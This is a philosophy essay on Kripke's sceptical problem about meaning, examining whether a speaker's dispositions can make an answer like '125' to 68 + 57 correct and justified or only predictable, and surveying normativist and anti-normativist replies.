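# Whether dispositions can justify a response as correct or only predict it

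## What is Kripke's sceptical problem?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt tends to dissolve in water, and most people who have been to school tend to say "125" when asked for 68 + 57. Dispositionalism is the view that a speaker's dispositions to use a word constitute, or at least determine, what she means by it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked this view in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He objected that a speaker's dispositions show what she will answer but not what she should answer.

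That complaint belongs to a larger argument that Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. He presented it, without endorsing it, as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke". An imaginary sceptic makes the argument, starting with a sum.

### Plus and quus

Suppose a speaker has never added a number as large as 57. The exact number doesn't matter. Alexander Miller points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference* that a finite creature has done only finitely many sums, so for every speaker there is some sum with numbers larger than any she has yet added. Someone asks this speaker for 68 + 57, and she works it out and says "125".

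The sceptic tells her that she should have said "5". He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" and "+" she has never meant addition (plus, for short). She has always meant another function, quus, which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers all fit both addition and quus. She once said that 12 + 10 is 22, and 12 quus 10 is also 22. The largest sum she can have done is 56 + 56, which is 112 on either function. Every problem she has met falls under the first line of the definition, where quus is the same as addition. The functions differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, as both are in 68 + 57. A longer record wouldn't help, because if she had added numbers up to a million, the sceptic would have made the functions differ from a million and one onwards.

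The answer "125" can be correct in two senses. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. The sceptic disputes only whether it is also correct in what Kripke calls the metalinguistic sense. It is correct in that sense if "+", as the speaker uses it, stands for addition. If "+" stands for quus, "125" is the wrong answer to the question she took herself to be answering.

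Kripke grants that the suggestion is "absolutely wild", but it isn't a contradiction, and if it is false, something about the speaker ought to make it false. The argument also applies to words that have nothing to do with numbers. Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, retells Kripke's example of a person who sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. Perhaps she always meant *tabair* by "table", where a tabair is any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair found there. All the tables she has so far called "table" were also tabairs.

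### What the sceptic grants

The sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory of everything she has said and done, faultless powers of calculation, and full access to every fact about her behaviour and her mind that might bear on what she meant. She may cite any kind of fact. His challenge therefore does not rest on doubts about memory or about how anyone can be certain of anything. In Kripke's telling, even an omniscient being who looked through all the facts would find none that settles whether she meant plus or quus.

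Given those concessions, the problem can't be the speaker's ignorance. Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, says that Kripke presents a constitutive problem as if it were an epistemological one. On his reading, the sceptic is really asking what makes it true that the speaker meant plus, though he seems to be asking how she knows that she did. A fact that made it true would be a *meaning-constituting fact*, and the sceptic claims that there isn't one.

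The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg reads the argument differently. She thinks it depends on what the speaker knows. On her reading, the speaker cannot show that "125" accords with her earlier uses of "+", so she does not know that it does, and someone who does not know how to go on with a word does not mean anything by it. Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, defends the usual reading against her, and Kripke's own remarks support him. Kripke writes that the challenge "is not really an epistemological one", and he calls the omniscient being a mere dramatic device. On both readings, the conclusion is that nothing makes it true that the speaker means plus.

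The sceptic talks about the past mostly for tactical reasons, since he could not state his doubt unless the words of the present conversation meant something. But today's uses of "plus" will soon be past uses, so if no fact about a speaker settled what she meant by it yesterday, no fact settles what she means by it now. The same argument applies to every word and every speaker, and the sceptic concludes that "there can be no such thing as meaning anything by any word". Kripke calls that result "insane and intolerable", and his own way of avoiding it relies on a speaker's agreement with her community.

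The speaker's obvious reply is that she learned a method for adding, not a list of examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. This method gives 125 and rules out 5. The sceptic answers that she has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, which agrees with counting for those heaps but differs for larger ones. Any further instruction she cites to explain "count" will contain words that he can reinterpret in the same way. A mental image doesn't settle what she meant either, since she can apply it in more than one way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that the sceptic considers and rejects, including the simplicity of the addition hypothesis and a special feeling that might accompany meaning plus.

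### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions for an answer to the sceptic (p. 11). The answer must say which fact about the speaker constitutes her meaning plus and not quus. It must also show, in a sense Kripke leaves open, what justifies her in answering "125" when asked for 68 + 57.

If some fact constitutes her meaning plus, it has to single out addition. It must make "4" the correct answer to "2 + 2", "110" the correct answer to "55 + 55", and so on, including for sums that nobody will ever do. A word's *correctness condition* is what must be the case for an application of the word to be correct, given what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the requirement that a meaning-constituting fact pick out the right correctness conditions the *extensionality condition*. Most philosophers accept it. A theory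 on which "green" applied to tomatoes would hardly be a theory of what people mean by "green".

Kripke's demand for justification is usually called the *normativity condition*, and philosophers agree far less about what it requires. Some take it to require that meaning plus obliges the speaker to answer "125". Others take it to require that meaning plus guides her when she answers, or gives her something she could cite in her own defence. All of them start from Kripke's thought that her answer of "125" must not be an arbitrary leap in the dark.

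### The dispositional theory

Most people who hear the puzzle soon make a suggestion that needs no instructions and no mental images. The speaker had never met 68 + 57, but if someone had asked her last week, she would have said "125". Isn't that enough to show that she meant plus? Henry Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, calls this the naive response and thinks it a perfectly good one. Kripke turns it into a theory of what meaning is. In its simplest form:

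A speaker means plus by "+" if and only if she is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with the sum of x and y.

To mean quus, likewise, is to be disposed to answer with the quum, as Kripke calls the result of quadding. (Jackman's complaint is that one can appeal to dispositions without equating what a speaker means by a word with one particular disposition to use it.)

The theory is attractive because a speaker's dispositions go beyond her record of past answers. A disposition can exist without ever showing itself, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Her dispositions therefore rule out quus in its original form, since she was ready to say "125" before anyone asked. The theory is also meant to be *reductive*. It has to describe the dispositions without saying what the speaker means or intends, because appealing to her intention to add would assume what the sceptic asked to have explained.

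Kripke raises three objections. Two of them concern which function the dispositions pick out.

The *finitude* objection is that some numbers are so long that a speaker would die before she had read them. She has no disposition to add those numbers, so on the dispositional theory as it stands, nobody means plus. Suppose its defender requires only that she be disposed to give the right answers to sums within her reach. Her dispositions then fit both addition and what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *skaddition*, which agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she is able to add and gives 5 for the rest. Asking what she would say with a longer life and a bigger brain does little to help, because Kripke replies that nobody knows and that she might go mad. If the defender adds that she would be carrying out her intention to add, he begs the question.

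The *error* objection concerns people who make systematic mistakes in addition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith reliably forgets to carry and so answers "28" to 19 + 19. The sensible description is that Smith means plus and makes mistakes. But the simple theory defines what Smith means by what Smith is disposed to say, so it implies that Smith means addition without carrying and that "28" is the correct answer. To avoid this result, the dispositionalist would have to identify some of Smith's dispositions as mistaken without first assuming that Smith means plus.

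Commentators classify the error objection in different ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it under normativity, because a theory that doesn't allow for mistakes doesn't allow for correctness either. That is fair, but the theory fails in Smith's case because it picks out the wrong function, and a theory that picked out addition would have dealt with the case. So error belongs with finitude, under the extensionality condition, and the two objections may well succeed or fail together. Jared Warren, who defends a dispositional theory, accepts that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the error problem.

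Kripke's remaining objection is about what a speaker *should* say, and it is supposed to hold even against a theory that identifies the right function.

### Predicted, correct, justified

The objection is easier to see if we distinguish three descriptions of an answer. An answer is predictable if someone who knew enough about the speaker's dispositions could have said in advance that she would give it. It may also be correct, and the speaker may be justified in giving it. In everyday arithmetic, all three descriptions usually apply to the same answer, which makes them easy to confuse.

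Take three people who all mean plus by "+", and ask each of them for 68 + 57.

Ann knows that she has to carry when she adds, but she never does. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, drops the 1, adds 6 and 5, and answers "115". Anyone who has watched her add could have predicted this. Her answer is wrong, and she has no justification for it, because she skipped a step that she knows the method needs.

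Instead of doing the sum, Ben pulls one of two hundred numbered slips from a hat and reads "125". His answer is correct, but nobody could have predicted it, and he had no justification for giving it.

Carla uses a calculator that has never given her a wrong answer. She types in the sum carefully, but a one-off electrical fault makes the calculator display 135, so she answers "135". She is justified by any ordinary standard, but her answer is wrong. It was also unpredictable, because everything anyone knew about Carla and her calculator gave reason to expect 125.

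So each of the three can hold while the other two fail. But Carla's justification is the everyday kind, a good reason to believe something about numbers, and it assumes that "+" stands for addition both on the calculator's keys and when she uses it. Kripke's sceptic questions that assumption. He asks what entitles a speaker to treat 125, and not 5, as the answer that her own past use of "+" calls for. A reliable calculator doesn't help, since the sceptic can also ask which function it was built to compute.

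Jackman finds the same three notions in Kripke's own discussion. Kripke insists that it is not enough to show that the speaker *would have* answered "125". One must also show that she would have been correct and that she would have been justified. Jackman observes that Kripke often treats these two demands together, but they are worth separating because a dispositional theory might meet the first without meeting the second. The theory tries to derive correctness from what a speaker would say. Her dispositions fix which function she means, and the function then fixes which answers are correct. Finitude and error are reasons to think that this derivation fails. But suppose a better theory repaired it, and some fact about her dispositions did single out addition for every pair of numbers, however large. Then "125" would be correct, given what she means, but it would not obviously follow that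 the disposition justified her in saying it.

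## What does the "will" versus "should" objection say?

Kripke makes the objection twice in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, first when he takes up dispositions (p. 23) and again after discussing finitude and error (p. 37). He thinks he is making the same point both times. Commentators disagree about what the point is, partly because some start from the earlier passage and others from the later one.

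### The jack-in-the-box

Kripke imagines a dispositionalist telling him that he is disposed to answer "125" and would have given the same answer in the past. He accepts both claims but asks how either shows that "125" was a justified answer and not "a mere jack-in-the-box unjustified and arbitrary response". Anyone who knows about the spring can predict that a jack-in-the-box will pop up when someone lifts the lid, but the toy has no reason to pop up. Kripke worries that a speaker's dispositions may likewise allow us to predict her answer of "125" without justifying it.

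He then asks which dispositions could justify her answer. Past dispositions are hard for her to know about. She had never encountered 68 + 57, so any claim about what she would have said is a hypothesis, and Kripke wonders how she can be so sure of it: "Do I record and investigate the past physiology of my brain?" Present dispositions would give "the right answer by definition". In a note, Guardo (2014), in *Semantic Dispositionalism and Non-Inferential Knowledge*, corrects this slightly. A speaker can give an answer that she had no disposition to give, as Carla did when she answered "135" with her faulty calculator. So if present dispositions decided what was correct, a speaker could still occasionally answer wrongly. The objection still holds, though, because she could never be disposed to answer wrongly.

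On the next page Kripke turns the complaint into a condition on any fact that could constitute a speaker's meaning. Whatever she does or is disposed to do, "there is a unique thing that I should do", and she must be able to learn from that fact what it is.

### Normative, not descriptive

On p. 37, Kripke supposes that a speaker means addition by "+" and asks how this bears on her answer to 68 + 57. According to Kripke, the dispositionalist treats the connection as descriptive, so that if she means addition, she will answer "125". He thinks this is wrong, and that she *should* answer "125" if she intends to accord with her past meaning. He writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

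If a white crystal doesn't dissolve in a glass of water, either it isn't salt or something has interfered, but the crystal hasn't made a mistake. Ann, who means plus, does make a mistake when she answers "115", no matter how regularly she forgets to carry the 1. Kripke says that computational error, the limits of a speaker's capacity and "other disturbing factors" may leave her not even disposed to respond as she should. In such a case, he writes, she has not acted in accordance with her intentions.

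He then says he has come "full circle" to his original complaint, that the dispositional account leaves out the fact that what a speaker meant justifies her present answer. He blames all the account's difficulties on that omission. So he regards the jack-in-the-box and the "should" of p. 37 as the same objection, and a good reading has to fit both passages.

The "should" of p. 37 comes with a condition, "if I intend to accord with my past meaning", so it is a *hypothetical ought*, one that holds only given some aim. For example, someone ought to leave now for the 9.15 train only if she wants to catch it. Similarly, a speaker who decides this morning to use "+" for putting numerals side by side, as programmers do with strings of text, can answer "68 + 57" with "6857" without violating anything in Kripke's sentence.

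The clause also connects what the speaker should say now with what she meant before. The sceptic has tactical reasons for talking about the past, but Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, doubts that they fully explain the clause. If they did, she argues, Kripke could have asked whether yesterday's answer was correct given what the speaker meant yesterday. He asks instead what she ought to say today, given what she meant earlier. Ginsborg also notes that Boghossian leaves the clause out when he quotes the sentence in later work. Boghossian still ends up with a hypothetical ought, but his depends on a different aim, since a speaker who means addition should answer "125" if she wants to tell the truth. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer by announcing a false total isn't trying to tell the truth, but she must still use "plus" as she always has for the lie to work.

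### The objection in premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. If a speaker means plus by "+", then, given that she intends to accord with that meaning, she should answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57.
2. If a speaker is disposed to answer "125", it follows at most that she will answer "125", not that she should.
3. Therefore, her meaning plus does not consist in her being disposed to answer "125", or in any larger collection of such dispositions.

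The conclusion doesn't follow yet. Premise 2 concerns what one can infer from a description of the speaker's dispositions, and the conclusion concerns what her meaning plus consists in. These can come apart. A person who knows that a glass contains H₂O, but has never studied chemistry, cannot infer that it contains water. Being water consists in being H₂O all the same. To get from the premises to the conclusion, Kripke needs a bridging premise:

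Bridge: a fact constitutes a speaker's meaning plus only if one can tell from that fact what she should answer.

Boghossian supplies one such premise when he writes that it ought to be possible to "read off" the correct use of a word from whatever property gives the word its meaning. (He adds in a note that he is only stating the objection, not assessing it.) Guardo supplies another. He thinks that a dispositional answer to Kripke must be an analysis of the concept of meaning, because the sceptic's argument makes us doubt that we understand that concept. An analysis must preserve whatever belongs to the concept, so if an ought belongs to the concept of meaning, the analysis must preserve it. But a dispositionalist may claim to have discovered what meaning consists in, as chemists discovered what water consists in, and she then has no obvious reason to accept either premise.

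"Should" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means only that "125" is the correct answer, almost everyone will accept premise 1, but premise 2 can be challenged, since perhaps the right dispositions *do* determine which answers are correct. If it means that the speaker has an obligation, premise 2 looks secure, but premise 1 needs defending. The objection's strengths and weaknesses therefore depend on the reading of "should", and four readings have had substantial support.

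### Correctness and obligation

Boghossian (1989) reads the "should" in its weakest sense. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else. He thinks this is enough to yield "a whole set of normative truths about my behaviour" with the word. On his view, the normativity of meaning is "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, whether correct use means true use or warranted use.

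He arrives at this by rejecting a proposal from Colin McGinn, who thought that a speaker uses a word correctly, in Kripke's sense, when she means by it what she meant earlier. Boghossian replies that any theory that says what a speaker means at any given time could satisfy that requirement, however crazy it was otherwise. A dispositional theory would satisfy it easily, since one can compare a speaker's dispositions on Monday with her dispositions on Friday. Kripke can't have had this requirement in mind, because dispositional theories are his main target.

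On the correctness reading, the objection is that a disposition does not divide a speaker's uses of a word into right and wrong ones. Boghossian supports the objection by arguing that people can be disposed to use words incorrectly.

But this repeats the error objection. If the normativity condition requires only correctness conditions, it adds nothing to the extensionality condition, yet Kripke introduces it with "But further", which suggests an additional requirement.

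On the prescriptive reading, a speaker who means plus is under a *categorical* obligation, one that binds her whatever she wants. A *prescriptive norm* sets out what someone ought to do, whereas a mere standard only sorts things. A metre rule, for example, sorts planks into long and short ones without requiring the carpenter to cut any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Åsa Wikforss, Kathrin Glüer, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller among the commentators who take Kripke to claim that meaning is prescriptive. They have also criticised that claim, and much of the dispute concerns whether the correctness of a use implies that the speaker ought to use the word that way. Daniel Whiting, who defends the claim, prefers to speak of permissions to apply a word correctly and obligations not to apply it incorrectly, and he allows that other considerations can defeat both.

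On this reading, a disposition doesn't oblige a speaker to respond in any particular way. Ann's tendency to drop the 1 when she adds doesn't oblige her to drop it next time, just as a tendency to carry the 1 wouldn't oblige her to carry it. The objection is then a case of the gap between what is so and what ought to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore compares it with J. L. Mackie's argument against moral facts, that the properties morality requires would be too strange to exist and too strange for anyone to detect.

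### Guidance and justification

Other commentators start from Kripke's talk of blindness and leaps in the dark. In their view, a speaker who answers "125" does so for a reason, and part of that reason must be that she means plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Kusch takes Kripke to require a mental state that guides the speaker, that she can cite to justify her answer, and that justifies the way she usually produces it. Jason Bridges places the paradox in the philosophy of rational explanation, which explains what people do by citing their reasons. Olivia Sultanescu and Claudine Verheggen require an account of meaning to show that people use words intentionally. None of these views requires categorical obligations, since a person can have a reason to take the earlier train without being obliged to take it.

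On the guidance reading, a disposition can explain an answer without giving the speaker a reason for it. A glass breaks because it is fragile, but fragility is not the glass's reason for breaking. Guardo makes the point in an earlier paper, *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, with the example of a well-trained parrot, which produces words regularly but means nothing by them. To follow a rule is to act out of a commitment to it. If the rule for "carmine" is to apply the word in accordance with a certain set of dispositions, as a dispositionalist might say, then a speaker who follows that rule must be motivated by those dispositions when she calls something carmine. Guardo makes this an explicit bridging premise, that nothing can determine the correctness criteria for a sentence unless it can also motivate the speaker's use of the sentence.

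He then adds that nothing can motivate a speaker in this way unless she can know about it without inference. This introduces the epistemic reading, on which meaning plus must give the speaker *internalist justification*, which is justification by something she is aware of and can see to be relevant. José Zalabardo finds this demand in Kripke. On Zalabardo's account, a speaker is justified in applying a word only if she decides by consciously engaging with the facts that determine whether the word applies.

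Crispin Wright raises a related puzzle. People know what they mean by their words without working it out, yet what they mean, like a disposition, has to fit what they would do in situations they have never considered. A theory of meaning has to explain how anyone could have that sort of knowledge. Wright offers this as his own complaint about dispositional theories, separate from Kripke's, but Guardo believes it is close to what Kripke had in mind. In Guardo's reconstruction, what a speaker means by a word can justify her usual, unhesitating use of it, but only if she knows without inference what she means. If meaning something just is having certain dispositions, she must therefore know of those dispositions without inference, including the ones that have never shown themselves, and she does not know of them in that way.

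Guardo defends the last step by considering how the speaker might learn about her dispositions. She can observe her own answers, but from those she learns only about dispositions she has already manifested. She can reason that if she was disposed to say "125" last week, she probably still is, but that is an inference. In principle she could track the state of her brain, but nobody does. So on the epistemic reading, a disposition lacks the right relation to the speaker's own knowledge. She finds out about it much as an observer would, and it can't be what makes her so confident of "125". Whether a speaker needs that kind of access to what justifies her is a separate question.

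Guardo's interpretation of Kripke makes good sense of p. 23, where the remarks about hypotheses and brain physiology would serve no purpose if the objection were simply that no "ought" follows from an "is". Page 37 is harder for him to explain. He concedes that it seems to fit the prescriptive reading almost perfectly, and he has to treat the word "descriptive" as shorthand for an argument about self-knowledge that Kripke doesn't mention there. In Guardo's favour, Kripke does say that p. 37 returns to the original complaint.

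Ginsborg agrees that Kripke wants a justification the speaker could cite, but she has a different view of what it would justify. She discusses a pupil in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* who has learned to write the series for "+2". He reaches 1000 and continues 1004, 1008, 1012. His teachers tell him to look at how he began the series. They appeal to what he wrote earlier, not to the truth of an equation, and he replies that he thought this was how he should go on. Kripke's speaker is likewise confident that "125" is the right way to go on from her earlier uses of "+". On Ginsborg's interpretation, Kripke requires the speaker's past meaning to justify that confidence, while Wittgenstein thought it needed no such justification.

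### A speaker who never errs

The p. 37 passage mentions error and finite capacity together with the "should", so a reader may suspect that the objection only restates those two problems. Jackman traces the large literature on the normativity of meaning to the problem of mistakes, which he does not think is serious for many replies that appeal to dispositions.

We can test the suspicion by removing both error and finitude and asking whether anything is still missing. Suppose that Dora never makes a mistake in addition, is never disposed to make one, and has no limits of time or memory. For any two numbers, she is disposed to answer with their sum. Her dispositions fit addition and no other function, so neither the error objection nor the finitude objection applies.

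On the correctness reading, the objection amounts to very little. A theory that identified meaning plus with having exactly Dora's dispositions would assign the right answer to every sum, even if her dispositions show us which answers are correct only when we already know that she doesn't err. It is hard to see what more a demand for correctness conditions could require.

The prescriptive reading gives a different result. Suppose a man has never stolen anything and never would. His tendency not to steal isn't what makes it wrong for him to steal. Similarly, if meaning plus obliges Dora to answer "125", her unfailing tendency to answer "125" doesn't explain the obligation. What she will say matches what she should say for every sum, but this doesn't show that her obligation is a tendency, just as the man's perfect record doesn't show that his duty is one.

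Guidance is also missing so far, because the description of Dora leaves out why she answers as she does. She may give the sum because it is the sum, or the right answer may just pop out of her, as if from a jack-in-the-box. Both possibilities fit all her dispositions to answer. As for epistemic justification, if the sceptic asked her why she should say "125" and not "5", she could reply that she always gives the answer she is disposed to give, and that it always agrees with addition. But to know that, she would have to infer it from her own record, and her confidence didn't come from any such inference.

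Dora therefore distinguishes the objection from the error problem on every reading except Boghossian's. She also shows that the gap between "will" and "should" would remain even if people always responded as they should.

### What Kripke said in 2021

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar on rule-following at the City University of New York, nearly forty years after the book appeared, that he had only hypothetical prescriptivity in mind for the "should". This is a one-sentence, second-hand report of a spoken remark, and an author's recollection after so long doesn't settle what a text means. But Miller and Sultanescu, who wrote the entry, both attended the seminar, and Miller is one of the commentators who had read the condition categorically. The remark also agrees with the "if" clause on p. 37 of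 the 1982 book.

This point counts most heavily against the categorical form of the prescriptive reading. Critics of that reading had argued that a speaker ought to use a word correctly only if she has some further aim, such as telling the truth. If Kripke never thought otherwise, their arguments may succeed against the claim that meaning creates categorical obligations, but they don't refute his objection to dispositionalism. The correctness reading is unaffected because it doesn't require an obligation, and the guidance and epistemic readings are unaffected too. Guardo says explicitly that a hypothetical justification would be enough for his argument. For example, a speaker may know without inference that she has always meant addition, and that knowledge may justify her in saying "125" only if she wants to speak the truth.

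The clarification creates a difficulty for Kripke, because hypothetical oughts are easy to find. If you want the salt to dissolve, you should put it in water. If Dora intends to answer as she was disposed to answer yesterday, she should say "125". Both oughts rest on facts about dispositions, so a disposition can support some kind of "should". Keeping the objection in its hypothetical form therefore requires a difference between these oughts and the ones that come with meaning. Verheggen proposes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that facts about meaning have hypothetical implications essentially, while natural facts have them only by accident. The fact that salt dissolves in water affects what a cook should do only because of what cooks happen to want to do with salt. On Verheggen's view, a fact that had no bearing on how a speaker should use "+" would not be a fact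 about what she means by it.

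## Does meaning imply an ought?

On the prescriptive reading, Kripke's objection needs the premise that anyone who means plus by "+" has an obligation to answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. A disposition doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so if the premise is true, a dispositionalist has to explain the obligation. Normativists accept premises of this kind because they think that what a speaker means by a word implies, by itself, how she ought to use it, which anti-normativists deny.

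In *Is Meaning Normative?* (2005), Boghossian explains that Kripke would need an ought that follows from what a speaker means without relying on her desires, because any fact implies oughts once we add the right desires. People must also be able to recognise this ought before they have a theory of meaning. If it rested on a disputed theory, a dispositionalist could reject that theory and keep her own.

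### The simple argument

The best-known attempt to supply such an ought starts from correctness. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who reject the attempt, call it the simple argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) traces it to Boghossian's paper of 1989. It moves from line 1 to line 2:

1. If "green" means green for a speaker, then it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
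2. If "green" means green for a speaker, then she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

To apply a word, in this sense, is to predicate it of something in an assertion. Someone who asks whether a lime is green, or supposes for the sake of argument that it is, hasn't applied "green" to it. For "+", the argument is that because "125" is the correct answer, the speaker ought to give it.

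Both sides accept line 1, which doesn't commit anyone to a view about what meaning consists in. So if line 2 followed from it, Kripke would have the kind of ought that Boghossian describes. But line 2 is ambiguous, and it helps to know what it would require of a speaker before asking whether it follows.

### Three scopes

The "ought" in line 2 can govern more or less of the sentence. Let M stand for '"green" means green for her', A for "she applies 'green' to x", and G for "x is green". There are then three readings, and each has had defenders:

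Narrow: if M, then (she ought to A if and only if G)

Intermediate: if M, then she ought to (A if and only if G)

Wide: she ought to (if M, then A if and only if G)

Suppose she means green by "green" and has a lime in front of her. On the narrow reading, she ought to call the lime "green". Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi favour this reading because it gives her no other way to meet her obligation. On the intermediate reading, she ought to make her use of the word match the lime's colour. Normally she would do that by calling the lime "green", but she could also paint it red and keep quiet. On the wide reading, she could also stop meaning green by "green".

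The wide reading is a poor fit for Kripke. Applied to "+", it obliges a speaker either to answer "125" or not to mean plus, without favouring either. Kripke wanted what she means by "+" to settle that she should answer "125".

### Too many green things

The narrow reading has a different problem. If she ought to apply "green" to a thing whenever it is green, then she ought to apply it to every green thing in the world, which nobody could do. Many philosophers hold that ought implies can, meaning that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Hattiangadi uses this principle to argue against line 2.

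The problem is worse in the arithmetical case, where a speaker who meant plus would be obliged to answer every sum, including sums too long to read in a lifetime. If ought implies can, she has no obligation to answer those, so her obligations stop at the same point as her dispositions do on the finitude objection. Kripke doesn't seem to have had this principle in mind. He writes that limited capacity may leave a speaker not even disposed to respond as she should, which is easier to understand if "should" refers to the correct response and not to one she has a duty to give.

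Retreating to the wide reading would help, since a speaker can presumably stop meaning green by "green". Daniel Whiting tried something else in 2007. He weakened "if and only if" to "only if":

If "green" means green for her, then she ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green.

This no longer requires her to call every green thing "green", but Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that it hardly restricts her at all. Nothing follows about what she ought to do if a thing is green, and if it isn't, it follows only that she has no obligation to call it "green". That is different from having an obligation not to, just as someone with no obligation to wear a hat may still wear one. So a speaker who calls a red tomato "green" hasn't violated any obligation.

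In 2009 Whiting replaced the "ought" with a "may":

If "green" means green for her, then she may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

I think this is the best version available to a normativist. Permission to call any green thing "green" doesn't oblige a speaker to do so every time. And if she may apply the word *only* to green things, then she may not apply it to tomatoes, a prohibition that the "only if" version didn't yield. She can always comply by saying nothing. But if she gives an answer to 68 + 57, "125" is the only one she may give, which comes close to Kripke's "unique thing that I should do".

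### A speaker who wants to mislead

Boghossian asks what a speaker should say if she means addition by "+" but wants to mislead her audience. It seems she should say a number other than 125.

Suppose a burglar finds a note saying that the code for a safe is 68 + 57. He is bad at sums, so he asks the owner for the answer, and she tells him "135". She means addition by "+", because otherwise she couldn't have used her knowledge of addition to tell which answer to avoid. Whiting's norm implies that she did something she may not do. But it is unclear what was wrong with her answer, since she had no moral duty to help him and didn't want to.

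In *The Normativity of Meaning*, a draft survey of the debate, Liebesman imagines a supervillain who will commit genocide unless a speaker applies "dog" to Fluffy the cat. Clearly, the speaker ought to apply "dog" to Fluffy.

Whiting replies that semantic obligations are only *prima facie*, meaning that other obligations can outweigh them. A person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break that promise in order to take an injured stranger to hospital, though they still had some obligation to keep it. On this view, the safe's owner had an obligation not to say "135", but she had better reasons to say it.

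The comparison with promising also suggests testing whether an overridden obligation leaves a trace. The person who missed lunch still owes her friend an explanation, but the safe's owner owes nobody anything, and it is hard to find a trace of the obligation she supposedly overrode. I don't think the test is decisive, because a normativist can say that some obligations are too slight to leave a trace.

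Hattiangadi argues that other duties can outweigh a prima facie obligation, but that not caring about it shouldn't make it disappear. Suppose two friends pass the time on a train by giving silly answers to sums, and neither cares whether the answers are true. Hattiangadi would say that they have no obligation to answer correctly, not even a slight one. Whiting would say that they are violating an obligation, though not a serious one, and that someone could criticise them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Verheggen finds Whiting's view unconvincing, because a speaker who misapplies a word on purpose does so because of what she means by it. The friends' answers are silly only because "+" means addition, so it is hard to see what a critic could tell them about its meaning that they don't already know.

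### What "correct" adds to "true"

These cases count against line 2, but anti-normativists also explain where they think the simple argument goes wrong. They accept that "125" is the correct answer but deny that "correct" implies any obligation. Boghossian accepted this view of assertion in 2005, when he wrote that "correct" in sentences like line 1 may just mean "true". He thought his earlier paper had described a real problem for dispositional theories, namely how to identify what a word is true of, but that "normativity" had been a misleading name for it.

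Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, supports the diagnosis with the example of an honest mistake. Someone sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says, "That's a horse." What she says is false, but she has broken no rule for the word "horse", because it was the right word for expressing her belief that the animal was a horse. She needs a better look at the animal, since she already knows what "horse" means.

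This doesn't prove that "correct" is never normative. Glüer and Wikforss claim only that the word has both normative and non-normative uses, as dictionaries record. The simple argument therefore needs an extra premise, that "correct" is normative in line 1. Without that premise, line 1 only sorts applications of "green" into two groups, and a speaker can know which group an application belongs to without being obliged to make or avoid it. Line 1 can't show which use of "correct" it contains, because both uses would sort the applications in the same way.

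Some normativists, Alan Millar among them, agree with Wikforss about the cow and look for another kind of correctness. In their view, a speaker uses a word correctly when it suits the belief she means to express, whether or not that belief is true. She would then make a linguistic mistake if she said "arcane" when she meant ancient. But if she regularly uses "arcane" that way, an anti-normativist can reply that the word means ancient for her, so she isn't making a mistake. The obligation to choose a suitable word also seems to depend on her wanting to be understood. In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* (2016), Whiting advises normativists to stick with line 1 instead.

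### How far the normativists' answers reach

Whiting therefore has to show that "correct" is normative in line 1, and Liebesman reports his argument for this. Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and she also applied "red" correctly to a red object, so she behaved correctly twice. If "correctly" had two unrelated meanings, that conclusion would be a pun, like saying that someone who sat by a river and then paid in a cheque had been to the bank twice. But the conclusion seems fine, and returning the wallet was correct in a normative sense, so applying "red" to a red object should be correct in that sense too.

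I think the argument shows that "correct" isn't simply ambiguous, but it doesn't show that all correctness is normative. Liebesman notes that correctness may be a *determinable*, a general property that comes in more specific kinds, as colour comes in red and blue. If I own a red ball and a blue ball, I own two coloured balls, but they aren't both red. Similarly, Sophie may have behaved correctly twice, in a normative way with the wallet and in a non-normative way with the word.

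To make this plausible, the anti-normativist needs a clear example of correctness that isn't normative. One candidate is the old rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. Such a sentence is incorrect by a stodgy grammarian's standards, but nobody ought to care. Whiting answers that such sentences aren't incorrect in any sense. Liebesman suspects that the debate no longer involves anything that could settle it. He suggests asking instead whether line 1 has the consequences that normativity is supposed to have, such as creating problems for theories that explain meaning in natural terms.

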